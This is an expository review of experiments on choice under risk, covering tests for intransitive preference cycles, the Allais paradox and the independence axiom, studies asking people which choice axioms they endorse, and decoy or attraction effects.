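The psychologist Michael Birnbaum agrees that the evidence for cycles is weak, but he doesn't think the triangle inequality can show this. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) gives an example of two people who answer the same three questions in each of 100 rounds.

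| Answers within one round | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, A over C | 33 | 0 |
| A over B, C over B, C over A | 33 | 0 |
| B over A, B over C, C over A | 34 | 0 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A (a cycle) | 0 | 66 |
| B over A, C over B, A over C (a cycle) | 0 | 34 |

Persons 1 and 2 both choose A over B, B over C, and C over A about two thirds of the time, and both pass the triangle inequality. But person 1 is transitive in every round, while person 2 never is. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know which answers came from the same round. Tversky's surviving records contain only the totals for each pair, so nobody can now check whether his participants were like person 1 or person 2.

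Birnbaum also questions the assumption that every choice is a fresh draw from the same mixture. If it were, two rounds close together would be no more alike than two rounds far apart. In the new experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, nearby rounds were more alike for 15 of the 18 participants, which would happen by chance about four times in a thousand. The participants' preferences seem to have drifted during the experiment.

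Totals can hide intransitive patterns that appear in individual rounds. One participant chose A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 85 percent and C over D 80 percent, but A over D only 20 percent. Any mixture of rankings with the first three rates would put A above D at least 55 percent of the time. Even so, the triangle inequality test was not significant (p = 0.09). Birnbaum found the complete cycle in 12 of the 20 individual rounds. If the choices were independent and transitive, a result that extreme would have a probability of at most 0.008. He is still cautious because there are five ways to pick four gambles from five, and one of them may look unusual by luck.

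### Using repeated choices to measure error

Birnbaum's alternative is the true-and-error model. It assumes that a person has one set of true preferences within a block of questions, transitive or not, and makes random errors in reporting them. The experimenter asks every question twice in each block. Since the true preferences stay the same, any change of answer must come from an error. If the error rate is e, a person gives two different answers with probability

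2e(1 − e).

For example, if people reverse 18 percent of their answers to a question, the error rate is 10 percent. In the model, each question can have its own error rate.

Repeating the choices also helps to identify true cycles. The student with a 10 percent error rate shows some cycle in 9 percent of her triples, but she shows the same cycle twice less than 1 percent of the time. Someone with the same error rate whose preferences are truly cyclic would repeat her cycle 53 percent of the time. The researcher uses the number of people who give each combination of answers to estimate the share who truly hold each of the eight possible preference patterns.

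*Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) applied this method to versions of Tversky's gambles. In one condition, 327 people chose between gambles with prizes 100 times as large as the originals. Error rates ranged from 4 to 13 percent across pairs, and only about 1 percent of people were truly intransitive on the three gambles analyzed. Most of the participants who gave consistent answers had the same transitive preference order.

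The same method has found much higher rates with other gambles. David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna designed 11 sets of three gambles to produce cycles and gave them to 100 people. One set contained these gambles, each with three equally likely prizes:

- X: £15, £15 or £3
- Y: £10 for certain
- Z: £27, £5 or £5

Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay the larger prize will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, reports that nobody showed this cycle twice. But 26 of the 100 participants showed the reverse cycle both times, and the model estimates that 51 percent truly had those reverse preferences. The estimates for the reverse cycle were 34 and 38 percent in two other sets of gambles, and averaged 18 percent over all 11 sets.

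The 51 percent estimate is the least secure of these, because the model fits that set of gambles poorly. Participants had to rank the three gambles between the two rounds, and the number who showed the cycle fell from 59 in the first round to 39 in the second. Ranking the gambles may have made some people's preferences transitive. The model fits the sets with estimates of 34 and 38 percent well, and their 95 percent confidence intervals start at 19 and 24 percent. Cycles were therefore common for some of these gambles, though not in the direction that Butler and Pogrebna expected.

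### Models that weigh differences

Ranyard and colleagues defend Tversky's finding with a model in which people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in chances of winning, whereas most theories of choice give each gamble its own utility. One participant in an earlier replication described making a similar comparison, explaining that the extra payoff was not worth the lower chance of winning.

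For Tversky's gambles the model needs only two numbers, s and t. If two gambles are d steps apart, the probability of choosing the one with the bigger prize is

1 / (1 + exp(−(s + td))).

When s is positive and t is negative, people tend to choose the bigger prize if the gambles are close together and the better chance of winning if they are far apart. If people switch somewhere between one and four steps apart, their majority choices form cycles. For participant 1, the best estimates are s = 2.52 and t = −0.98, which fit the participant's choices closely.

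| Steps apart | Predicted rate of choosing the bigger prize | Observed average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 81% |
| 2 | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 40% | 43% |
| 4 | 20% | 15% |

A simple model can allow cycles with only two free parameters. MNL with a separate utility for each of the five gambles has four and cannot produce this pattern.

Ranyard and colleagues fitted this model and a version of Tversky's threshold rule to Tversky's data and four replications. The choices of 35 percent of the 116 participants strongly supported a model in which their preferences violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the choices of 23 percent strongly supported one in which they violated the triangle inequality. These figures count the 26 people excluded by pretests as having no cycles. In the three studies that tested everyone, the figures are 40 and 26 percent.

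These rates are far higher than those of Regenwetter and colleagues, partly because the two groups use different tests. Regenwetter and colleagues test whether chance could explain the gap between a person's choices and the nearest mixture of rankings, and for participant 1 it could. Ranyard and colleagues use Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one model than another. They compare each model with one that places no restrictions on the ten choice rates. Participant 1's choices are about 1,400 times as probable under the difference-weighing model as under the unrestricted one, but only a tenth as probable under a mixture of rankings. The difference-weighing model has only two parameters and rules out most possible results, but it still fits these choices. The mixture allows many more results, and participant 1's choices fall just outside them.

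Ranyard and colleagues also tried to predict who would show cycles, using either a pretest or the same people's choices in another part of the study. Of the 29 people they expected to violate weak stochastic transitivity, 20 made choices that strongly supported a model with violations, compared with 5 of the other 31. Random mistakes would be hard to predict this well. But the result is weaker evidence against mixtures than against random mistakes, because someone with a stable mixture of rankings, like the first advisor, would show the same majority cycle each time.

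### Response times

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use a different kind of data to separate cyclic preferences from errors and mixtures. They start from the well-established findings that people make fewer mistakes and decide faster when one option is clearly better for them.

The first advisor illustrates why speed is informative. She chooses the alumni center over the library on Mondays and Fridays, when the two are next to each other in her ranking. She chooses the library on Wednesdays, when it is first and the alumni center is last. If her rankings are evenly spaced, the two are twice as far apart on Wednesdays, so the choice is easier and she should make it faster. An observer who counted only her fastest choices would mostly see her choose the library. The same pattern holds for the other two pairs, so choosing one place over another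 two-thirds of the time does not establish that she prefers it on average.

The method counts x as preferred to y only if, for every time limit, the person chose x within the limit at least as often as y. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that when this condition holds, every model in a very broad class must give the same preference, however the errors are distributed. The class includes mixtures of rankings as well as fixed preferences with errors. If the condition holds for every pair in a cycle, no transitive model in the class can explain the choices.

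They applied the method to two existing experiments with gambles. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the other, 30 people chose 20 times from each of ten pairs while lying in a brain scanner. One of the 30 made these choices:

- $400 at 41 percent over $425 at 38 percent, 65 percent of the time
- $425 at 38 percent over $450 at 35 percent, 90 percent of the time
- $450 at 35 percent over $400 at 41 percent, 60 percent of the time

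Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count this as a genuine cycle because the preferred gamble in each pair was ahead at every time limit. Another participant had a similar cycle, with rates of 55, 80 and 60 percent, but the researchers treat that case as undecided because the lead changed in one pair when they looked only at faster choices.

The method could establish every preference in only 21 percent of the possible loops of gambles in the first experiment and 54 percent in the second. Of these, 19 percent were intransitive in the first experiment and 14 percent in the second, or roughly 4 percent and 6 to 8 percent of all possible loops. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard the number of intransitive loops they found as a minimum, since some undecided loops may also be intransitive.

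They call their evidence conclusive, but the proof concerns a person's true choice rates and response times, which an experiment can only estimate. The participant in the scanner chose $450 over $400 in 12 of 20 choices, and a fair coin tossed 20 times comes up heads at least 12 times about a quarter of the time. The cycles are harder to dismiss as chance when taken together than individually. The method also assumes that people choose faster when the choice is easier. If they took longer over some options for other reasons, such as a display that was harder to read, the method could identify the wrong preference.

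### What remains in dispute

Even a clear violation of the triangle inequality does not prove that preferences are intransitive. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a person with one fixed ranking, x over y over z, who makes mistakes 5 percent of the time between x and y and between y and z, but 25 percent of the time between x and z. The sum is then 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, above the inequality's limit of 1. This error pattern would be odd, since x and z are furthest apart in the ranking and should be the easiest to tell apart, but choice rates alone cannot rule it out. Some of the 23 percent in Ranyard and colleagues' estimate could therefore be transitive people with unequal error rates.

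Regenwetter and colleagues also object to forcing people to choose. Someone who cannot decide between two gambles has to pick one anyway, and the experimenter records a preference that may not exist. They recommend letting participants say they have no preference. They concede that a mixture of intransitive preferences might explain the same data, but see no need for one when a mixture of rankings fits so well.

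Researchers agree more about Tversky's threshold rule, which few participants seem to follow. Ranyard and colleagues found clear support for cycles from a threshold rule in only 4 of their 116 participants, compared with 31 for cycles from weighing differences. Birnbaum cites a more direct test, in which people chose between a gamble paying either $4.25 or $3.25 and one paying either $7.25 or $1.25. When both gambles had a 5 percent chance of the larger prize, 95 percent of people chose the first. When both had a 95 percent chance, only 7 percent did. Someone following a threshold rule would make the same choice both times, ignoring the chances because they were equal for the two gambles.

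Birnbaum suspects that some of Tversky's participants did choose in cycles because of how the gambles were displayed. Two wheels with slightly different slices can look identical, and a person who treats the chances as equal will choose the gamble with the bigger prize, even if she would otherwise value each gamble separately. If that is right, printing the chances as numbers should remove most of the cycles, and a model of preference would not need to allow for them. The cycles should remain if people instead weigh the differences between gambles, as Ranyard and colleagues believe.

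## Choices that break expected utility: preference or mistake?

Since 1952, economists have argued over whether people who break an axiom are making a mistake or expressing a preference. The argument began when Maurice Allais, a French economist, asked Leonard Savage, an American statistician, some questions about lotteries. Savage's answers broke a form of the independence axiom, which his own theory of choice relied on. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, examine how Savage then convinced himself that he had made an error. Allais did not think the answers were mistaken. According to Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, Allais meant the example as an argument about how a rational person may choose, not about how real people do.

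### The Allais paradox

In the best-known version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the number determines the prize.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain. They also choose D over C because the chances of winning are almost the same and D's prize is five times as large.

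Under expected utility theory, a person multiplies the utility of each prize by its probability, adds up the results and picks the lottery with the larger total. With prizes in millions, choosing A over B means that

u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1),

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5).

Choosing D over C means that

0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

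and subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves

0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1),

which contradicts the result for A and B. If u(0) is 0 and u(5) is 1, for example, A over B requires u(1) to be more than 10/11, and D over C requires it to be less. No utility function can do both, however much the person dislikes risk.

If the last column of the table is covered, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. Someone who picks A and D is therefore responding to the last column, even though it is the same for A and B, and the same for C and D. This breaks branch independence, the special case of the independence axiom which says that changing an outcome two lotteries share should not change the preference between them. Still, she can give a reason. If she picks B and draws ticket 1, she has given up a certain million, whereas with C or D she expected to win nothing anyway.

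Pooling different people's choices cannot explain the pattern, although it could for the red and blue buses. Anyone who maximizes expected utility picks either A and C or B and D, so in any mixture of such people A is as popular as C. Random slips can produce A with D, but they produce B with C just as often if people slip equally often in both pairs. Researchers therefore look for more cases of A with D than of B with C, although errors could also cause this difference if one pair is harder than the other.

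In *Ever since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) credit the Allais paradox with prompting a family of theories that relax the independence axiom. But the paradox does not always appear. The paper cites Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, who analyzed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding." It is most likely to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, or when the lotteries involve small probabilities.

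### Why the distinction matters

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) defines a mistake as a violation of an axiom that a person would retract once she understood the axiom and what her choices implied. Whether a model should include such violations depends on its purpose. An insurer forecasting sales will not explain the independence axiom to its customers first, so its forecast has to allow for their mistakes. An adviser choosing a policy for a customer should ignore any violation the customer would retract.

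Whether a choice reflects a preference or a mistake can also matter for forecasts. A preference should persist when an insurer redesigns its brochure, but a mistake may not, and a model fitted to choices people made with the old brochure would then predict badly.

### Asking people which axioms they want to follow

Nielsen and Rehbeck tested 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, on six axioms. Three were transitivity, independence and branch independence. The others were:

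- Dominance: if one lottery offers at least as good a chance as another of beating any given amount, and a better chance for some amount, choose it.
- Removal: a lottery chosen from three should still be chosen when one of the others is no longer available. Nielsen and Rehbeck call this IIA, but it is closer to regularity, applied to single choices.
- Consistency: choose the same way whenever the same pair comes up.

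Participants first decided, for each axiom, whether to have the computer apply it for them or to make the relevant choice themselves. Colored circles stood for the lotteries, so participants did not know which lotteries the axiom would apply to. To check that people were not simply agreeing with everything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C rather than A," and six meaningless rules.

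Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck took from earlier experiments to provoke as many violations as possible. Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and the lotteries they had chosen. They could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Any decision, including a revision, could determine their pay.

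The table's second column gives the share of people who selected each axiom, and the third gives the share of those people who broke it at least once. The last three columns show how they responded to each violation, leaving out a few who made other changes.

| Axiom | Selected it | Broke it | Changed lotteries | Dropped axiom | Changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
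| Consistency | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Removal | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| All violations | – | – | 47% | 13% | 37% |

The violation rates are not comparable across axioms, because people had four chances to violate dominance and only one to violate branch independence. The rates also do not show how often people break the axioms in ordinary life, since the questions were chosen to produce violations. People who had selected an axiom as one they wanted to follow did not break it less often. They broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had not selected it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

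When participants resolved a conflict between an axiom and their choices by changing only one or the other, they kept the axiom 79 percent of the time. They selected rules opposite to the axioms only 11 percent of the time, and when they resolved a conflict with one of those rules, they kept the rule only 36 percent of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes, though they warn against generalizing to all of them.

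The evidence is much weaker for independence, the axiom Allais and Savage disagreed about. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated that part of the experiment online with 500 people. Participants changed their lottery choices in 31 percent of conflicts with independence and in the same share of conflicts with its opposite. If people are equally willing to revise their choices to suit a senseless rule, their revisions are weak evidence that they accept independence.

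The more reflective participants were also no more inclined to follow Savage. People with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their lotteries to fit the independence axiom about twice as often as they dropped the axiom (36 versus 17 percent). Those with above-average scores did each about equally often.

### A similar experiment with the opposite result

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) kept the three stages in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* but changed much of the detail. They tested dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a different form of consistency, under which two lotteries with the same prizes and chances are interchangeable. They did not test the full independence axiom, but branch independence is the part of it that the Allais choices break.

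The main experiment had 237 participants, mostly undergraduates in Bonn. Everyone could revise their choices, whether or not they had selected the axiom or broken it. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it.

With 237 people and four axioms, there were 948 cases to classify. The person never broke the axiom in 59 percent of them, and behaved ambiguously in another 16 percent. Of the remaining quarter, 70 percent were intentional violations and 30 percent were mistakes. If the ambiguous cases are included, about 43 percent of violations were intentional, 19 percent were mistakes and 38 percent were neither. Nielsen and Rehbeck found a similar share that were neither, so the results of the two experiments differ for the roughly 60 percent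 of violations that people resolved clearly.

Herweg and colleagues wanted participants to see why someone might reasonably break an axiom. One of their lotteries offered a 20 percent chance of €30 and a 42 percent chance of €9. The alternative offered the same chance of €30 but only a 38 percent chance of €9, so it was worse. A single random number from 1 to 100 determined both payoffs, and participants saw what each lottery paid for each number. For one block of 20 numbers, the better lottery paid nothing and the worse one paid €30. Someone who would hate to miss that €30 might choose the worse lottery on purpose.

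### What could explain the gap

This table compares the share of clearly resolved violations that were intentional. For Nielsen and Rehbeck, a violation counts as intentional if the person dropped the axiom rather than changing their lottery choices.

| Axiom | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues, only people who first selected the axiom | Herweg and colleagues, everyone | Herweg and colleagues, everyone, plain display |
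|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 42% | 13% | 45% | no violations |
| Transitivity | 7% | 43% | 73% | 83% |
| Consistency | 0% | 45% | 75% | 71% |
| Branch independence | 0% | 63% | 91% | 87% |

Much of the gap comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck counted only people who had selected the axiom, which left out anyone who rejected it from the start. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom.

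The full sample may overstate intentional violations, although the restricted sample probably understates them. Herweg and colleagues count a participant as an intentional violator if she does not select an axiom, breaks it and then clicks through the revision stage without changing anything. About 70 percent of their intentional cases involved no change of mind about the axiom. But a participant who didn't select the axiom may have had no objection to it. As Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to let a computer apply it for her.

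The absurd rules may also have mattered, because a reasonable rule may look better next to its opposite. In Bonn, where the absurd rules were left out, only 68 percent of the participants selected transitivity and 40 percent selected branch independence, compared with more than 80 percent for each in Ohio. Herweg and colleagues also let people revise all their choices about an axiom together, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck presented one conflict at a time. Because these changes were made together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

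The display does not seem to explain the gap. Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 people the same lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, which lists only the prizes and their chances, and the intentional shares barely changed for three of the axioms. The exception was dominance, which about half of the participants broke when they could see which numbers paid what, but nobody broke with the plain list. A model of preferences over prizes and chances cannot account for this difference, because the prizes and chances were the same in both displays.

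The two experiments differ most on branch independence. But Nielsen and Rehbeck's figure comes from only 22 violations on a single question, about a dozen of which participants resolved by changing their lottery choices. This sample is too small to settle whether people regard Allais's choices as mistakes.

### Repeating the experiment

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reran Nielsen and Rehbeck's analysis on the original data and got the same figures. They then corrected the original tests, which treated several answers from one person as independent and gave more weight to axioms with more questions. Overall, people still sided with the axioms more often than with their opposites, but when each axiom was tested separately, the difference was significant only for removal and transitivity.

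Finding no difference for the other four axioms is weak evidence that none exists, because few people had selected the opposites of these axioms. There were only seven violations of the opposite of consistency and eight of the opposite of branch independence. The result for independence is firmer because the larger online sample also showed no difference.

Bayle and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 451 people, limited to the removal axiom. Those who had selected the axiom and broken it corrected 21 percent of their violations on average, compared with 7 percent for its opposite. This confirms the direction of the original result, but the correction rate in the laboratory had been 71 percent on the same measure. Online participants may have paid less attention. 78 percent selected the axiom and 51 percent selected its opposite, so at least 29 percent selected both.

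On independence, Bayle and colleagues agree with an older finding. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people written arguments for the axiom, and most of those who had violated it were not persuaded. Two larger experiments with real payments have since confirmed that violations persist. Bayle and colleagues interpret this as a rejection of the axiom, but they also suggest that people don't correct violations of complicated axioms because they don't recognize them. Describing the preferences of someone who rejects the axiom requires a richer model, but someone who never understood it may just need a better explanation.

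### Violations of more basic axioms

Most of the theories that followed Allais drop only the independence axiom. In rank-dependent utility, for example, people replace each probability p with a weight w(p). With u(0) set to 0, a person can choose both A over B and D over C only if

1 − w(0.99) > w(0.11) − w(0.10).

For the paradox to occur, raising a chance from 99 to 100 percent must matter more to the chooser than raising it from 10 to 11 percent. Under expected utility the two increases matter equally, so it cannot. Honda and Sun (2024) apply different utility functions to different lotteries, which produces violations of independence that some leading theories cannot.

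Rank-dependent utility and most of its rivals still assume ordering, which means that a person can compare any two lotteries and that their preferences are transitive. They also assume dominance. Prospect theory, the best-known alternative to expected utility, originally allowed violations of dominance, but Tversky and Daniel Kahneman revised it in 1992, partly to rule them out.

Dembo and colleagues tested all these assumptions together. Each of 168 students at Berkeley and UCLA divided 50 budgets among three securities. One of three equally likely states would occur, and only the security for that state would pay out. Prices changed from one budget to the next, so the researchers could check whether one set of preferences explained all 50 decisions.

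A student can easily violate dominance in this task. Suppose she buys one unit of a security that costs 1 and two units of another that costs 2, spending 5 in total. Swapping the quantities would give her the same chances of each payoff for 4, so buying more of the expensive security wastes money whatever her attitude to risk.

The researchers scored each person by how much they had to shrink her budgets before her choices stopped contradicting a set of axioms. A score of 0.95 means she may have wasted up to 5 percent of her money.

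| Requirement | Median score | Share of students above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 0.97 | 63% |
| Ordering and dominance | 0.90 | 28% |
| Expected utility (adds independence) | 0.87 | 16% |

On average, students fell 12.5 percentage points short of satisfying ordering and dominance, and requiring independence as well added only 2.3 points to the shortfall. For 85 percent of students, the shortfall from ordering and dominance was larger than the addition from independence. Theories that relax only independence can explain at most those 2.3 points.

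Dropping transitivity would not help much either. Every student who broke the ordering requirement also contradicted herself directly, by choosing one bundle when she could have afforded another and then choosing the second when she could have afforded the first. Intransitive preferences allow cycles of three or more bundles, but not these pairwise reversals.

The scores may understate violations of independence, because they reflect a person's worst contradictions and not the total. If her budgets have to shrink by 12 percent to remove violations of dominance, that reduction also removes any smaller violations of independence. Dembo and colleagues partly answer this objection by simulating students who chose at random but had similar dominance scores. The simulated students fell further short of expected utility than the real students did, so the small gap is not just an artifact of the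 score.

A more serious limitation is that every state had a one-in-three chance. People are most likely to make Allais's choices when a probability is close to zero or one, and this experiment had few such cases. In a separate dataset of 46 people who faced two states with unequal chances, departures from independence were about as large as those from ordering and dominance. A richer model could therefore be worthwhile for insurance against rare disasters, even if it adds little for ordinary portfolios.

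Relaxing independence barely improved predictive accuracy for the three-state budgets. Dembo and colleagues report that Ellis, Kariv and Ozbay, using the same data, found that expected utility captured on average 85.1 percent of the predictable variation in a person's choices, while models that relax independence captured 85.2 percent.

Dembo and colleagues do not want to remove mistakes from their data, because they are trying to describe how people choose. They suggest two other ways to enrich the standard model. One is to assume that people consider only some of the bundles they can afford. The other is to let preferences depend on a reference point that changes with the budget, such as the safest bundle available. With either change, the options a person rejects could affect which one they choose, as decoys do in experiments.

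## Decoy options in experiments

A simple way to test whether the options people reject influence what they choose is to add an option that hardly anyone will pick. In the first decoy experiment, reported in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982), Huber, Payne and Puto asked students to choose a six-pack of beer knowing only each one's price and average rating in a blind taste test.

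| Beer | Price | Quality rating (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

The target is cheaper and the competitor tastes better, so a student could reasonably choose either. The decoy costs as much as the target and has a lower rating, so nobody should choose it over the target. The experimenter can also make the $2.60 beer the target by offering a third beer that is worse than it, with a price of $3.00 and a rating of 70.

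### Relative and absolute shares

A decoy can break IIA without breaking regularity, as one survey illustrates. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) offered about 2,000 web users a choice of televisions described by price and a picture rating out of ten. The competitor cost $503 and was rated 8.0, and the target cost $350 and was rated 5.5. Half the users could also choose a decoy that cost $339 and was rated only 3.5. The decoy was $11 cheaper than the target but clearly a bad deal.

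| Menu | Competitor | Target | Decoy | Target's relative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two televisions | 71% | 29% | – | 29% |
| Three televisions | 56% | 28% | 16% | 33% |

The last column shows the target's relative share, which leaves out everyone who chose the decoy. Under IIA this share should be the same in both menus, but it rose by four points, just enough to be statistically significant. The target's share of all choices fell by a point, so regularity held. A random utility model can fit these figures, but only if nearly everyone who chose the cheapest television preferred the most expensive one to the middle one.

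If r is the target's relative share and d is the decoy's share, the target's absolute share is

r(1 − d).

Regularity fails only if the target's share of all choices is higher with the decoy than without it. When nobody chooses the decoy, any rise in the target's share relative to the competitor's violates regularity as well as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The more people choose the decoy, the larger that rise has to be before regularity fails.

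Frederick and colleagues suspected that the people who chose the decoy were clicking at random to get back to the page they had been reading. If so, about as many people must have clicked on each of the other televisions at random. After removing these clicks, the researchers estimated that the target's share rose from 10 to 23 percent, which would be a large violation of regularity. The conclusion therefore depends on what one assumes about the 16 percent who chose the decoy.

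Many recent experiments leave out the pair, the menu with only options A and B, and compare two menus of three, one with a decoy for A and the other with a decoy for B. Regularity still implies that A's share alongside its own decoy cannot exceed its share in the pair, and the same is true of B. Since the shares in the pair add up to 100 percent, the absolute shares of A and B, each measured alongside its own decoy, cannot add up to more than 100 percent.

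Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, recommend using absolute shares to measure the attraction effect. They also found that the way many researchers calculate relative shares is biased. Suppose someone chooses the target over the competitor 30 times to 20 with one decoy, and 10 times to 15 with the other. The relative shares are 60 and 40 percent, which average 50 percent and show no effect. The biased method pools all 75 choices and gives 53 percent, only because more of the choices were made with the first decoy. When Katsimpokis and colleagues applied better measures to five published studies, at least a quarter of the results changed.

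### The first results

Huber and colleagues gave 153 business students choices in six categories, including beer, cars, restaurants and lotteries. Each category had two possible targets, and each target had two decoys, which made 24 comparisons. The target's share was higher with the decoy in 18 of them, and the average gain over all 24 was 9.2 percentage points. Only 2 percent of choices went to a decoy, so the target's absolute share rose almost as much as its relative share, and that rise in absolute share violates regularity.

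The averages ranged from 16 points for televisions to 2 for lotteries, but each comparison included only 33 to 40 students who saw the decoy. One comparison could easily be off by 15 points or more, so the overall average is more reliable than the figure for any single product.

Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. In 69 of 552 cases, students switched from the target to the competitor, and in 40 they switched from the competitor to the target. The target's share was 56 percent with the decoy and 53 percent without it. Huber and colleagues suggest that this effect was smaller because some students repeated their earlier answers. The 40 switches toward the target show that many students changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the decoy.

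The effect averaged 13 points when the decoy, such as a $1.80 beer with a rating of 40, was worse than the target on the target's weaker attribute. The gain was only 4 points when the decoy, such as a $2.20 beer with a rating of 50, was worse on the target's stronger attribute.

One explanation for the larger effect is that the decoy stretches the range of ratings, so the competitor's 20-point advantage looks smaller. But a decoy rated 30 stretches the range further and worked no better than one rated 40, so Huber and colleagues concluded that the range could not be the whole explanation. They also considered a simpler explanation, that people choose the target because the only easy comparison on the menu is between the target and the decoy.

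### Decoys people can see or taste

By 2014 marketing researchers had published dozens of attraction effects, mostly with products described by two numbers. Frederick and colleagues ran 38 studies to test whether the effect extended to more realistic choices. In the first 19, people could judge at least one attribute without a number. They tasted jelly beans and Kool-Aid, looked at photographs of hotel rooms, or chose between films they knew. The decoys included a moldy orange, half-strength Kool-Aid and the film *Speed 2*.

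None of the 19 studies found a significant attraction effect. When people chose between cherry and grape Kool-Aid, 53 percent took grape, but 39 percent did after they had also tasted diluted grape. The target's absolute share fell in 14 studies, but it would often have fallen even under IIA, because some people chose the decoy. The target's share relative to its competitor is a fairer test of whether the decoy helped. It rose in six studies, fell in 12 and barely moved in one. On average it fell by one to three points, depending on how much weight the larger studies get.

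Most of these studies were too small to be informative on their own. A typical study had 250 people, enough to reliably detect only changes of about 18 points or more, twice the average that Huber and colleagues reported. Together, the 19 studies contain more than 4,600 choices, enough to rule out an average gain of nine points for options like these.

Frederick and colleagues then kept the options the same and changed only how people saw them. In one study, the competitor was a 73 percent chance of $12, the target a 28 percent chance of $33, and the decoy a 28 percent chance of $30. Some people read the chances as percentages, and others saw them as the shaded part of a wheel. In another study, students saw either a rating of a television's picture or a sample of the picture itself.

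| Options | Display | Target's share without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, top prize $516 | Numbers | 14% | 28% |
| Gambles, top prize $516 | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, top prize $33 | Numbers | 21% | 37% |
| Gambles, top prize $33 | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | Numbers | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions | Picture | 53% | 35% |

The decoy raised the target's share significantly in all three numerical versions and in none of the others. The display also mattered without a decoy. For the $33 gamble, replacing the percentages with a wheel raised the target's share by 13 points, almost as much as the decoy did in the numerical version. A model that lets preferences depend on the menu would still not predict this change, because the menu was the same.

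Across their studies, Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of the five comparisons that used only numbers, in two of the five that combined numbers with pictures or words, and in none of the 27 where people could directly experience at least one attribute. They also failed to reproduce five earlier experiments that had reported the effect with more realistic options. In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) similarly found only 11 reliable effects in 91 attempts.

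Numbers may matter because they let people calculate how much of one attribute they give up to get more of another, which nobody can do for the taste of grape and cherry. Suppose one car gets 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, and a second gets 35 and costs $35,000. Each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000. Add a third car that gets 36 and costs $42,000, and the last mile per gallon costs $7,000, which makes the second car look like good value.

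### What a fair test requires

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that a decoy works only if people notice that the target is better than the decoy and see the decoy as an inferior version of the target rather than a serious rival. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (Brendl, Atasoy and Samson, 2023) takes both conditions from the reply. *Mapping Context Effects Across Preference, Perception, And Belief-based Judgments* (Cai and Pleskac, 2025) cites the reply for the further claim that the effect is strongest when the target and competitor are about equally attractive.

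Some of the realistic studies probably didn't meet these conditions. One used jalapeño popcorn as a decoy for butter popcorn, but some people like jalapeño. In the hotel study, 13 percent chose the decoy. The fruit studies used a better decoy, bruised or moldy fruit that hardly anyone wanted, and the target's share still rose by at most one percentage point. But many people in those studies may have preferred apples or oranges too firmly for any decoy to change their choice.

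The reply explains the gamble results less well. Only one of the 204 people who saw the $30 decoy on a wheel chose it, so they evidently noticed it was worse. The target and competitor were also closer in popularity with wheels than with percentages. The wheels therefore met the conditions at least as well as the percentages did, but the effect appeared only with percentages.

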